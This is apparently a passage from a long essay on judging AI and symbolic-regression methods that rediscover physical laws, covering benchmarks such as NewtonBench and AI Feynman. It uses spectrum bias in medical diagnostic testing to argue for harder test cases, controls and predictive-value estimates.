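NewtonBench, an earlier benchmark, contains 324 interactive tasks in 12 areas of physics, and the solver chooses the experiments. According to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), the tasks use altered versions of well-known laws with consistent units, and they vary in both the difficulty of the law and the complexity of the system around it. Because the units are consistent, a solver can't spot the change by checking them.

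*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models reached roughly 30% on NewtonBench's complex tasks, and that minimal noise halved their performance. Those results are older than GPT-6 and depend a lot on the setup. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) uses the same tasks without noise, so its scores would not be comparable with scores from noisy runs.

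NewtonBench also gives the solver some help. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out that the relevant variables are already known in each task. NewtonBench's grading also ignores the values of constants, which is reasonable because anyone can fit them once the form is right. But a solver that remembers Newton's law and is told which variables matter may need to change only one exponent, so a lucky guess is more likely than in a test that adds a new term.

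A failure on NewtonBench can also be ambiguous. *LLM-IDEA* (2026) notes that the argument that NewtonBench's tasks are solvable assumes a rich enough sample of data. A solver that chose poor experiments may have collected data that fit several laws equally well. This would be a failure of experimental design, and the same solver might have done well if given a good dataset. LLM-SRBench, a benchmark for language models that search for equations, also uses problems designed to reduce memorization.

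Wiemann and colleagues went further from familiar physics by building 22 simulated worlds with features such as forces that fade unusually fast, hidden particles, extra dimensions, and interactions that change over time. A model places test particles, receives noisy records of their motion, and then submits a program that predicts the motion and a written explanation of the physics. It passes only if the prediction error is below a threshold and another language model scores the explanation at least 0.9 out of 1 on a human-written rubric.

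The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed on 26.4% of the worlds in a single attempt, and on 50% when one success in five attempts was enough. GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions but passed on only 21.7% in a single attempt. Requiring an explanation makes the test harder to pass, because a flexible formula can sometimes predict motion well without describing what causes it. The models did worst on worlds with hidden structure, such as dark matter. Wiemann and colleagues think the main cause was too little experimentation. In one failure, a model measured at too few different times to notice that the force was changing.

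A newer test, in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026), includes an unaltered world as a control. Its first scene is a room with three balls, a decorative gray tile and ordinary physics, and fourteen other scenes each change one law. Any strange law a model reports in the ordinary room is a false positive.

### Whether altered laws are fair

A physicist who sees an attraction that weakens with distance is right to try an inverse square first. A test that alters the exponent penalizes this habit, and a method that scores badly for that reason might do better on real problems, where background knowledge usually helps. This is a reasonable complaint about some altered laws, but how much it matters depends on what the testers tell the solver.

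Huang and colleagues told the models to recover the simulator's structure from their own experiments and to aim for a physically reasonable formula, but did not tell them that someone had altered a published law. A model that submitted the Beer–Lambert law for light-absorption data was therefore making a sensible guess, although it was also supposed to check the guess against the data. Wiemann and colleagues avoided this problem by warning every model that the laws of physics might be different in the simulated universe. The best model still failed on most worlds in a single attempt, so the lack of a warning is unlikely to explain all the failures on altered laws.

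An added term may also be hard to notice. Huang and colleagues' limit on noise applies to the law as a whole, so noise could hide a term that contributes little. GPT-6's 42% shows that a good solver can recover many of the altered laws, but the available data may not have been enough to recover some of the others.

An unfair alteration weakens the test in both directions. With the invented numbers, if the alteration cuts an inferring method's chance of success from 60% to 30% and a recalling method's chance stays at 10%, the likelihood ratio after a success falls from 6 to 3. A success is therefore still real evidence that the method infers. The ratio after a failure rises from 0.44 to 0.78, so a failure is little evidence either way.

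It also makes sense to penalize methods that rely on published formulas, because nobody has a formula for the reader's unexplained dataset, and the reader needs to know how the method performs when recall can't help. Background knowledge can still help with altered laws like those of Huang and colleagues, because their changes are scientifically plausible. Someone who understands earthquakes might well suspect that the ground absorbs energy over distance, and could then check this against the data. Changing the exponent in the law of gravity to 1.5 is harder to justify, because nothing a physicist knows about gravity would suggest that value.

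However, if AI agents propose the alterations and a judge chooses the simplest and most plausible one, another language model might guess it without any data. Huang and colleagues' cold-recall test covered the published formulas, so it does not rule this out. Testers could give the models the altered problems with the simulator switched off and count how often they still submit the full altered law. This would also replace the invented 10% in the likelihood ratio with a measured number.

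## Comparing the known laws with the unknown ones

Suppose tests on altered laws show that the invented method really does infer laws from data. Its score of 18 out of 20 is then a fair measure of how often it recovers laws like the 20 its makers chose. The score may not apply to all laws, because those 20 were not a random sample. People had already discovered every one of them, and discovered laws probably differ from undiscovered ones.

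### How known laws come to be known

People tend to find first the laws that suit their methods. Kepler had the best planetary tables in the world, but he needed four years and about 40 failed attempts to work out that the orbit of Mars is an ellipse, as Udrescu and Tegmark recount in *AI Feynman* (2019). An ellipse has a simple formula. If the orbit had been an irregular curve, Kepler might never have found its law, and a law has to be known before it can be used in a rediscovery test.

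Known laws also tend to be short and to use few variables. The friction between two sliding surfaces, for example, is the force pressing them together times a constant. This formula is one of the 100 that Udrescu and Tegmark took from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics* for their AI Feynman collection. Although they favored the most complex equations in the lectures, none of the 100 has more than nine variables. They also left out every equation with a derivative or an integral, which excludes Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism and Schrödinger's equation.

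The variables in a known law already have definitions. A program that rediscovers the ideal gas law receives columns for volume, temperature and the number of molecules, and has to work out the pressure from them. Physicists had to develop the concept of temperature before anyone could fill in that column. Li and colleagues think it is evidently impossible to determine physical equations without physical concepts. Some methods try to find the concepts too. Fang and colleagues designed AI-Newton to build concepts and laws together from raw data, and the network of Iten and colleagues had to find its own variables. These are counterexamples, but both programs found concepts that physicists already had.

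The data for known laws are often cleaner than real data. For Newton's law of gravitation, Udrescu and Tegmark generated random inputs, mostly between 1 and 5, and computed the force from the formula. They let the gravitational constant G vary like any other input, which *Deep symbolic regression for physics guided by units constraints* (2023) lists among the limitations of their test set. In nature G has a single value, which a scientist would have to work out. Their program recovered the formula only when the random error in the force was at most about one part in 100,000, and few measurements are that accurate. Later test sets are more realistic. One, SRSD, keeps the Feynman formulas but draws the variables from realistic ranges, according to *Fast Symbolic Regression Benchmarking* (2025).

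Finally, testers who use a known law know that there is a law to find. The energy stored in a spring is half its stiffness times the square of how far it stretches, so a program that returns no formula for spring data has failed. SRBench, a widely used benchmark for symbolic regression, also includes real-world datasets, and *ParFam* (2023) notes that nobody is certain whether these have a concise formula. The same doubt applies to protein folding. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins very accurately without a formula, and *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* leaves open whether a formula exists that scientists have missed.

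### Reweighting the score

If known laws are easier than unknown ones, the obvious correction is to score each level of difficulty separately and then combine the scores in the proportions expected among unknown laws:

expected recovery on unknown laws = Σ (group's share among unknown laws × recovery rate in that group)

where the sum runs over the difficulty groups. The proportions of easy, middling and hard cases in a set are its case mix. Medicine calls the error of ignoring a change in case mix spectrum bias.

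Suppose the invented method's 20 known laws split up as follows, and suppose its makers guess that unknown laws are mostly hard. These numbers are invented too:

| Group | Recovered | Share of the known laws | Guessed share of unknown laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14 of 14 | 70% | 10% |
| Middling | 3 of 4 | 20% | 30% |
| Hard | 1 of 2 | 10% | 60% |

With the known laws' proportions, the formula gives 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.90, the original score. With the guessed proportions, it gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.625. The expected recovery rate of the same method therefore falls from 90% to 62.5%.

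The fall in the recovery rate also lowers the method's predictive value. In the earlier example, where half the datasets contained no law, 18 of its 36 formulas (50%) were right. With a recovery rate of 62.5%, an average of 12.5 of the 36 (about 35%) would be right.

The 62.5% is unreliable because the guess about unknown laws gives the most weight to the group with the fewest tests. One success in two attempts is very little evidence about the method's true recovery rate on hard laws. A true rate of only 1.3% would still give a 2.5% chance of recovering at least one of the two, and a true rate of 98.7% would give a 2.5% chance of missing at least one, so the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 99%. Putting these two extremes into the formula, with the other groups' rates unchanged, gives an expected recovery on unknown laws of between 33% and 92%. Even that range is too narrow,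 because 3 out of 4 on the middling laws is also weak evidence.

Testing more hard laws would make the estimate much more precise. If the method recovered 25 of 50 hard laws, the 95% interval for that group would be about 36% to 64%, and the overall estimate would lie between about 54% and 71%. Altered laws are useful here because testers can make as many as they like.

The shares of easy, middling and hard laws among the unknown ones are a guess, which more testing does not improve. Guessing 30%, 40% and 30% would give an estimate of 75%, and other guesses would give anything from 50% to 100%. The correction also assumes that a hard unknown law is about as hard for the method as a hard known one.

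Difficulty is hard to define because the same law can be hard or easy to find depending on the notation, and nobody knows the best notation for an unknown law. Udrescu and Tegmark's program failed on a formula for the force on an electric charge near a conducting sphere, and they calculated that its brute-force search would need about 100 times the age of the universe to find it. They attributed part of the trouble to a factor of 4π, which would have disappeared if they had written the formula with a different standard constant. With an added symbol for squaring, the program could have found the rest quickly.

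Unknown laws may also include a group that the test set doesn't cover, such as laws that need a variable nobody has defined. The test set gives no recovery rate for this group, so we can only put limits on the overall rate. Suppose that 20% of unknown laws belong to this group and the rest have the case mix guessed above. The method then recovers 0.8 × 0.625, or 50%, of all unknown laws if it fails on the whole group, and 70% if it succeeds on all of it. The gap between these limits grows with the size of the group, which nobody knows.

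### One hundred out of one hundred

Udrescu and Tegmark reported that their program, AI Feynman, recovered all 100 formulas in their collection, while the best competing software, Eureqa, recovered 71. The result was a major advance for symbolic regression, but people can easily read too much into it.

If the 100 formulas were random draws from some population of laws, recovering all of them would be strong evidence of a high recovery rate in that population. A program with a true recovery rate of 97% has only about a 5% chance of recovering 100 in a row, so the 95% lower bound on the rate would be about 97%. But the bound would apply only to that population, and a random sample of laws from physics textbooks would not be a random sample of all laws.

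Udrescu and Tegmark selected the more complex formulas from a textbook and left out those with derivatives and integrals, so the formulas were not a random sample even of that book. They also adjusted the program and its settings to do well on these formulas, so they say readers should view them as a training set. After fixing the settings, they chose 20 harder formulas from other physics books, and the program recovered 18. That is a better test, although they picked formulas that were famous as well as complicated.

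The program looks for ways to make a problem smaller. It first combines some of the variables based on their units. Then it trains a neural network to imitate the data and checks whether the network's output stays the same when two inputs change by the same amount. For gravitation, the force doesn't change if both bodies move the same distance in the same direction, so the program can replace two coordinates with the difference between them. It also checks whether the formula splits into parts with no variables in common. When the problem is small enough, the program tries polynomials and then a brute-force search. Without using units, it still recovered 93 of the 100.

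The same program did much worse on other collections:

| Formulas | Recovered |
|---|---|
| The 100 textbook formulas on which Udrescu and Tegmark tuned the program | 100% |
| The 20 harder textbook formulas | 90% |
| Mostly arbitrary combinations of mathematical functions | 66.7% |
| Textbook formulas from the Feynman collection, with irrelevant columns in the data | 0% |

Udrescu and Tegmark attribute the 66.7% to the lack of symmetry in arbitrary formulas, which leaves the program little to simplify. They point out that such formulas are unlikely to occur in real problems. This is a fair defense if it also holds for unknown laws.

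The 0% comes from *Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery* (2022), which tested eight programs on data with irrelevant variables added. The highest recovery rate by any program was 20% on easy formulas, 7.5% on medium ones and 2% on hard ones. The test differed from the original in other ways, such as using more realistic ranges for the variables, so the irrelevant variables may not account for the whole drop. But someone with an unexplained dataset seldom knows which variables matter, so the 0% is at least as relevant to them as the 100%.

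### Reasons to expect unknown laws to be like known ones

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences* (Wigner, 1960) is the classic statement of why past success in physics might continue. It describes the usefulness of mathematics in science as "bordering on the mysterious" and compares physicists to a man with a bunch of keys who has to open several doors and always finds the right key on the first or second try. But the man begins to doubt that each door has only one key, and Wigner thought the success of mathematical concepts raises the same doubt about whether our theories are the only ones that would work.

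Udrescu and Tegmark are more specific. They say that most possible functions are so complicated that finding them from data is nearly impossible, but functions in physics often have some of these properties:

- The variables have units, which must match on both sides of the equation.
- The formula, or part of it, is a polynomial of low degree.
- It combines a few elementary functions, each with one or two inputs.
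- It is smooth.
- It has symmetries, like the one that lets the program replace two coordinates with their difference.
- It splits into parts with no variables in common.

Any physical law, known or unknown, must have matching units. Symmetry is also likely to carry over to unknown laws, because an undiscovered force between two bodies would probably not depend on where in space the pair is. The other properties are regularities that people have noticed in known formulas, and Udrescu and Tegmark acknowledge that the reason for them is controversial and not fully understood.

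*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* gives a possible reason why physicists could find simple laws one scale at a time. What happens at one scale of distance, energy or time often depends very little on the details at other scales, so a law with a few parameters can describe each scale separately. Scales often don't separate this way for electrons in solids, or in much of chemistry and biology, so there may be no simple law to find there.

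Constantin, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Patterns in the Equations of Physics*, looked for regularities by counting. They collected four sets of formulas: the 100 from Feynman's lectures, 78 from Wikipedia's list of equations named after people, 852 from a handbook of physics, and 71 proposed formulas for the energy of the inflaton, a hypothetical field in theories of the early universe. They counted how often each symbol appeared, including variables and constants as well as operations, and ranked the symbols from most to least common. In the first three sets, frequency fell with rank r approximately as

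f(r) ∝ e^(−r/3)

so that each symbol was about 72% as common as the one ranked above it. Multiplication made up 22% of the symbols in the Feynman set, while the hyperbolic tangent made up less than 0.1%. Random formulas of similar length showed no such pattern. They had nearly equal frequencies within each type of symbol.

This is good evidence that known physics formulas have a common style. It is weaker evidence about unknown ones, because physicists wrote all four sets. Constantin and colleagues suggest that the requirement for units to match explains much of the pattern, and this requirement should constrain unknown laws too. But they also mention efficient communication and a preference for familiar mathematics, which are facts about physicists. To separate these explanations, they propose having a program evolve formulas that only have to fit data about physical phenomena, then checking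 whether the same pattern appears. They say preliminary experiments support the idea that the pattern comes from nature.

Of the four sets, the inflaton formulas are the closest to unknown laws, since many of them are speculative. Their symbol frequencies fell more slowly, approximately as e^(−r/4). Constantin and colleagues think the freedom to speculate may have contributed, but all 71 formulas describe the same quantity and most have only one variable, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of speculation. Constantin and colleagues also left out laws with derivatives and integrals, as Udrescu and Tegmark did.

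Constantin and colleagues recommend using the pattern to steer symbolic regression toward formulas that look like physics. This would probably help find unknown laws if they have the same style as known ones. But it would raise a program's score on known laws even if unknown laws differ, so a rediscovery test could not show whether the steering helps with unknown laws.

### Laws that nobody had thought of

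The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues from the history of science that today's scientists are probably missing reasonable alternatives to their theories. Scientists often choose a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if the right theory is among the candidates. But they have repeatedly failed to think of reasonable alternatives to the well-established theories of their day, as became clear each time a new theory was later accepted. *Conceiving the Inconceivable* (Buonocore, Margoni and Pero, 2023) summarizes this argument, known as the problem of unconceived alternatives.

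This is worse than having to choose between known explanations. *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of children who play violent video games and are aggressive in the playground. The games might cause the aggression, or something else, such as bullying, might cause both. Researchers can test these possibilities, but not an explanation that nobody has thought of.

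A symbolic regression program also works by elimination and can test far more candidates than people can, but every candidate combines columns and operations that people supplied. If the right law needs a variable that isn't in the table, the program can't find that law, however long it runs. Stanford's argument is an induction from known cases, so a critic can ask whether past theories are enough like present ones to support it. Anyone who rejects the argument for that reason should be equally careful about inferring from a rediscovery score that a program will find unknown laws.

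Zahavy, of Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that Einstein could not have inferred general relativity from observations, because Newton's theory fitted them almost perfectly. The one known anomaly was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an unseen planet, Vulcan. A program that looked for the simplest formula with the smallest error would have had almost no error to reduce. Zahavy thinks such a program might have added Vulcan instead, because curved spacetime makes the theory more complicated at first and simpler only later. Einstein started from a thought experiment about a person in free fall, who would feel no gravity. Astronomers observed starlight bending around the Sun only after he had finished the theory.

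I find the historical point convincing, but one historical case can't establish Zahavy's further claim that language models are structurally incapable of making such a leap. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* argues against a fundamental limit on AI creativity, citing an OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It says the difficulty is judging which of many new ideas are worth pursuing. Both papers agree that AI systems have not yet produced a theory like Einstein's.

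*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* also distinguishes laws that summarize a pattern from theories that start from a principle. Kepler's laws described how the planets move, and Newton's theory explained why. The paper describes the division as rough, since Kepler believed he was explaining the motions, and Maxwell reached his equations using a mechanical model that physicists later discarded. The paper lists formulas that AI systems have found, but no new principle or mathematical framework.

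Almost all rediscovery tests use formulas that summarize a pattern, or treat a formula from a deeper theory as if it only summarized a pattern. Even Newton's law of gravitation was treated this way in the test by Lemos and colleagues. They had already built in the mechanics, so the method only had to fit a formula to forces. In the reweighting calculation, laws that need a new principle belong to the group with no known members, so a high score on the other groups is no evidence about whether a method can find them.

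How much this matters depends on what someone wants from the method. A physicist seeking a successor to general relativity should give a rediscovery score very little weight. The known cases are a better guide for a biologist who wants a short formula relating five measured quantities, because that formula would be more like Kepler's laws. The biologist's main worries are that the scales in a living cell may not separate, in which case no short formula exists, and that the five quantities may not include the one that matters.

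## Choosing test cases and controls: what medical testing found

Doctors also have to try every new diagnostic test on people whose condition they already know before they can rely on it for anyone else. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) credits Ransohoff and Feinstein with first describing spectrum bias, in 1978, though not by that name. Medical researchers have since measured how much better a test can look in a study of clear-cut cases than in ordinary practice.

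### A blood test for cancer

Thomson, Krupey and colleagues (1969), in *The Radioimmunoassay of Circulating Carcinoembryonic Antigen of the Human Digestive System*, described a blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA), a protein associated with colorectal cancer. Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett recount the test's history in *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature*. Of 36 people with advanced colorectal cancer, 35 had raised levels, while healthy people and people with various other conditions had much lower ones. These results suggested that doctors might use the test to diagnose the cancer, or even to screen for it. But its accuracy fell sharply when researchers tried it on patients with less advanced colorectal cancer and on patients with other cancers or other gut disorders. Doctors gave up on it for diagnosis and screening, and kept it as one part of the follow-up for patients already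 diagnosed.

The test missed many early cancers and gave positive results for other illnesses. Rule and Goleski-Reilly (1973), in *Carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA) "fingerprints"*, listed alcoholic liver disease, ulcerative colitis and Crohn's disease among the conditions that could cause a positive result. MacSween, Warner and colleagues (1972) developed a version that detected 85% of colon cancers but also reacted to some lung and breast cancers.

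Stevens, Mackay and Cullen (1975), in *Carcinoembryonic antigen in an unselected elderly population*, ran the test on blood from 956 elderly residents of an Australian town, who had not been chosen for being sick or healthy, and checked their health records four years later. Of the 44 who tested positive, 6 (14%) had died of cancers associated with CEA, and 15 were heavy smokers. Of the 912 who tested negative, 18 (2%) had developed such cancers. A positive result therefore did mean a higher risk, but the test had picked out only 6 of the 24 people with these cancers. Comparing this with 35 out of 36 is a little unfair, since some of the cancers may have started after the blood samples were taken.

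The test still does better on advanced cancers. In *Head‐to‐head comparison of the diagnostic value of fecal and serum carcinoembryonic antigen* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the blood test caught 65% of late-stage colorectal cancers and 40% of early ones, with the threshold set so that 85% of cancer-free people tested negative. Even these figures may overstate the test's accuracy, because the study excluded people with a history of inflammatory bowel disease, which includes ulcerative colitis and Crohn's.

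### How much the choice of patients matters

A test's accuracy can differ even among patients at the same clinic. *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (1992) reports on 366 consecutive adults whose doctors had ordered a urine test for infection. Before seeing any results, the doctors wrote down how likely they thought an infection was. Laboratory staff who did not know these estimates then ran a rapid dipstick test and a bacterial culture, and the dipstick was judged against the culture. The dipstick detected 92% of infections among the 107 patients whose doctors had thought an infection more likely than not, and 56% among the other 259.

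The 56% estimate is very uncertain (95% interval 3% to 79%), probably because few patients in that group had an infection. But the interval for patients with typical symptoms starts at 82%, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. A researcher who enrolled only patients with typical symptoms would have called the dipstick excellent, and a doctor who relied on that report for patients with vague complaints might have missed nearly half of their infections.

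Usher-Smith and colleagues explain why this happens. Doctors diagnose many diseases when a continuous measurement, such as blood sugar in diabetes, is above some cutoff. Every measurement has some error, but a small error changes the diagnosis only for people near the cutoff. Severely ill people and healthy people are far from it, so a test will make few mistakes in a study that enrolls only these two groups. Similarly, a pregnancy test would seem more accurate at an antenatal clinic than in the wider community, where some women are in the first days of pregnancy.

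Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, used 184 studies of 218 tests to estimate how study design affects reported accuracy. They summarized each test's accuracy as a diagnostic odds ratio, the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. Studies that recruited sick people and controls separately reported odds ratios 3.0 times as high as those from studies of patients in ordinary practice (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5).

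For example, a test that detects 90% of sick people and wrongly flags 30% of healthy ones has an odds ratio of (0.9/0.1) / (0.3/0.7), or 21. If a study's design tripled the ratio to 63 without changing the 90% detection rate, the test would appear to flag only 12.5% of healthy people.

Lijmer and colleagues compared published studies, which may have differed in other ways too. But *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* also found consistent evidence that this design and the severity of patients' disease affect the results. The effects it found were generally stronger for sensitivity than for the rate of false alarms.

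### From patients to laws

The patients in these studies correspond fairly closely to the cases in a test of a law-extraction method:

| Diagnostic test | Law-extraction method |
|---|---|
| Patients with advanced disease | Textbook laws, with clean data and only the relevant variables |
| Patients with early disease | Laws with a small effect compared with the noise |
| Healthy volunteers | Columns of random numbers |
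| Patients with a similar illness | Datasets where a wrong formula fits nearly as well as the right one, or where some formula fits but there is no law |
| Everyone who comes to the clinic with symptoms | The datasets that people will actually give the method |

Reweighting the scores for easy and hard laws can correct only the recovery rate. Measuring the false-proposal rate requires controls, which are cases that contain no law of the kind sought. A rediscovery test without controls is weaker in this respect than the early CEA work, which at least included healthy people.

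Datasets of random numbers are the easiest controls to make, but they are probably too easy a test. A method that rejects any formula with a large error will return few formulas for random numbers, which shows little about how it handles data that some formula fits well by accident. For example, if two quantities both rose steadily over the same twenty years, a short formula will connect them even if they are unrelated.

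A method can also find the wrong formula when the data do follow a law. A pendulum's period depends slightly on how far it swings, but if all the swings in the data are small, a formula that leaves out the angle will fit almost perfectly. Such data don't contain enough information to choose the right formula.

### How often a proposed law is right

Suppose the makers of the invented method now test it on 40 datasets that contain no law. Twenty are random numbers and 20 are look-alikes, which some short formula fits well by chance. The method returns a formula for 1 of the random datasets and 11 of the look-alikes, so its false-proposal rate is 12/40, or 30%, much lower than the 80% (16 out of 20) assumed earlier.

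Suppose also that its recovery rate of 90% holds for new laws, and that one new dataset in five contains a law of the kind sought. Out of 100 new datasets:

- 20 contain a law. The method returns the right formula for 18 of these and a wrong formula for 2.
- 80 contain no law. The method returns a formula for 24 of these anyway.

Suppose a method is run on 100 datasets. When a dataset contains a law, the method returns the right formula 90% of the time and a wrong one otherwise. When a dataset contains no law, it still returns a formula 30% of the time. If 20 of the datasets contain a law, the method returns 44 formulas, of which 18 are right, so its predictive value (the share of its formulas that are right) is about 41%. If 80 contain a law, it returns 72 right formulas, 8 wrong ones, and 6 for datasets with no law, so its predictive value is 72/86, or about 84%. The predictive value rises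 only because more of the datasets contain a law.

In general, if a share p of datasets contains a law, R is the recovery rate and F is the false-proposal rate, then

predictive value = pR / (p + (1 − p)F)

This assumes that the method always returns something when there is a law to find. With R at 90%, the formula gives:

| False-proposal rate | 1 in 5 datasets has a law | Half have a law | 4 in 5 have a law |
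|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 10% | 64% | 82% | 88% |
| 30% | 41% | 69% | 84% |
| 80% | 21% | 50% | 75% |

Doctors do the same calculation. Merck Manuals' *Distribution of test results of a hypothetical leukocyte esterase test* gives the example of a urine test that detects 71% of infections and wrongly flags 15% of women without one. If 5% of the women tested have an infection, only 20% of the positive results are right. If 30% have one, 67% of the positive results are right.

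The result depends heavily on which controls the makers choose. With only random numbers as controls, they would have measured a false-proposal rate of 5%, and a predictive value of 75% when one dataset in five contains a law. With only look-alikes, the rate would have been 55% and the predictive value 28%. Neither pair of figures is right for every user. The look-alike figures would be too pessimistic for someone whose datasets are mostly noise, so the controls should match the datasets the user expects.

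Forty controls are also too few for a precise answer. With 12 false proposals out of 40, the 95% interval for the false-proposal rate runs from about 17% to 47%, which gives a predictive value between 31% and 54%. Even if the method had returned nothing for all of 20 controls, its actual false-proposal rate could still be as high as 14%, and its predictive value as low as 58%.

Users usually have to guess what share of new datasets contain a law, but they have some control over it through the datasets they choose. A physicist who measures a few quantities in a simple system has good reason to expect a short law. Someone who runs the method on thousands of public datasets, without a particular reason to expect a law in them, should expect most of the formulas it finds to be wrong. Doctors similarly get more reliable positive results by testing people with symptoms.

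Correcting for this share is not enough, because the recovery rate and false-proposal rate can also change with the datasets. Usher-Smith and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a test for bacterial infection. In a study that compared 40 patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 from an orthopedic clinic, the test detected 97% of infections and correctly cleared 97% of the other patients. A doctor whose patients have a 10% chance of infection would calculate from these rates that 78% of positive results are right. But a study of the general population found rates of 72% and 92%, which means only 50% of positive results are right. Likewise, 41% is an optimistic estimate for the invented method if new laws are harder to find than the 20 known ones.

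### A benchmark with an ordinary room

One recent test of law discovery, the LongChang benchmark in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (October 2026), does include a control. It compares an ordinary room with 14 rooms that each have one altered law. In one altered room, heavier objects fall more slowly, and in another, balls swap colors when they touch.

The models are prompted to explore freely and report what they learn, with no assigned task and no hint that anything is unusual. In up to 100 turns, they can push, throw and hold objects and build devices such as a pendulum. Another language model, GPT-6.1-Sol, then judges each report. A discovery counts only if the report identifies the altered law, including the conditions under which it applies, and the recorded experiments support the report's claims. For the ordinary room, the judge rejects any report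 that claims a nonexistent anomaly or gives an unsupported explanation of ordinary behavior.

Only one of the twelve models, GPT-6-Astra, discovered anything, and it succeeded in 16.7% of its runs in the altered rooms. Experiments supported 97.6% of its reports, but only 19.0% of the reports identified the whole law, so most of its failures were incomplete rather than false. For instance, in a room where red balls attract each other, one report established the attraction but not how it changes with distance. Claude Opus 5 identified the law in 16.7% of runs, but none of its reports passed the evidence check.

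The judge rejected 36.1% of all reports on the ordinary room. DeepSeek-Flash, for example, noticed that a ball traveled farther on a decorative gray tile and concluded that the tile had less friction. It had given the ball equal pushes on and off the tile, but the ball was already moving before each push, so the difference could have come from its starting speed. A set of random numbers would not contain this kind of look-alike. The 36.1% also includes poor explanations of ordinary physics, so it is not exactly a false-proposal rate.

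The control is also very small. The paper's percentages correspond to three runs per model in each room, or 36 reports on the ordinary room, of which 13 were rejected. None of GPT-6-Astra's reports were rejected, but a model that made a false claim 60% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of making none in three runs. The judge is from the same company as the only model that succeeded, and the paper acknowledges that language-model judges may endorse unsupported findings.

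None of Gemini 3.7 Flash's reports on the ordinary room were rejected either, but it stopped after about 11 turns on average and discovered nothing. A model that makes few claims has few chances to make a false one, just as a diagnostic test that always comes back negative never gives a false positive. So a score on controls is informative only alongside a score on cases where there is a law to find.

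The experimenters also tried telling GPT-6-Astra that the room might or might not contain unusual rules, and giving it a clue. Its discovery rate rose from 16.7% to 28.6%. Methods get even more help in most rediscovery tests, because every case contains a law and the method is given the relevant variables.

### Assembling the cases

Jaeschke and colleagues list questions that doctors should ask about a study of a diagnostic test. Among other things, doctors should ask whether the patients resembled those in ordinary practice, whether the researchers compared the test with an independent right answer without knowing its result, and whether they described the method well enough for others to repeat it. STARD, a set of reporting standards for such studies, adds that researchers should describe how severe the patients' disease was. Most of this carries over to law extraction:

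1. Decide which datasets the method is for, and describe their noise, size and number of variables.
2. Choose known and altered laws that cover this range, including laws with small effects and datasets with irrelevant columns.
3. Add controls, and include look-alikes as well as random numbers. A real dataset with its most important variable removed is a good source of these.
4. Before running anything, fix the settings and the rule for when a formula counts as a proposal.
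5. Mix the laws and controls together, so that the people running the method can't tell which is which.
6. Report the recovery rate for each level of difficulty and the false-proposal rate for each type of control, with the number of cases behind each.
7. Calculate the predictive value for several guesses about how many new datasets contain a law.

The false-proposal rate depends on what counts as a proposal. A program like PySR returns a list of formulas even for random numbers, so if every list counted, the rate would be 100%. A user might instead accept a formula only if its error on new data is below a threshold, and could use the controls to set that threshold, as Li, Zhao and colleagues did for the CEA test.

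A stricter rule would also miss some real laws. Suppose that under such a rule the invented method recovers 14 of its 20 known laws, returns a wrong formula for 1 and nothing for the other 5, and its false-proposal rate falls to 10%. If one new dataset in five contains a law, the method would propose 23 formulas per 100 datasets, and 14 of them (61%) would be right. Whether this is better than 18 right formulas out of 44 depends on how much work it takes to check a wrong one.

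### Where the comparison with medicine stops

Medicine's best remedy for spectrum bias is to enroll ordinary patients before anyone knows who is sick, then find out who is. Jaeschke and colleagues describe a study of lung scans for blood clots that did this. Its investigators gave 731 patients with suspected clots both the scan and an angiogram, an X-ray of the blood vessels, and treated the angiogram's result as the correct diagnosis. Another 150 patients whose scans suggested that a clot was unlikely had no angiogram, or an unreadable one. The investigators followed them for a year without treatment, and none developed a detectable clot.

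Researchers can collect unexplained datasets, but they have no equivalent of an angiogram to show which ones contain a law. Every rediscovery test therefore has to start from cases with known answers, like a medical study that recruits the sick and the healthy separately. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* warns that such studies tend to select clear-cut cases because they don't begin with people of unknown status.

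Finding a dataset with no law is also harder than finding a person with no disease. Li, Zhao and colleagues could check by colonoscopy that their controls had no tumors. Testers can be sure that a dataset contains no law if they generate it themselves, but these artificial datasets may be much easier to reject than real ones. With a real dataset, they can only say that nobody has found a law in it, so a formula that a method returns for it could be either a false proposal or a discovery.

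Researchers could give a method unexplained datasets now, record its formulas, and wait for scientists to find out which are right. But scientists would probably settle the easy cases first and look hardest at formulas that already seemed promising. The lung study had a milder form of this problem, because 92% of patients with more worrying scans had an angiogram, compared with 69% of those with reassuring ones. The study could correct for this by following the remaining patients, because a year of good health without treatment is strong evidence that a patient had no serious clot. If nobody finds a law in a dataset for a year, that is much weaker evidence that there is none.

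## Counting the attempts that were not reported

The calculations so far accept the invented method's reported record, in which it recovered 18 of the 20 known laws its makers tried. But readers can't tell from that record whether the makers left out laws that the method failed to find, or adjusted the method until it found them.

### Laws that dropped out

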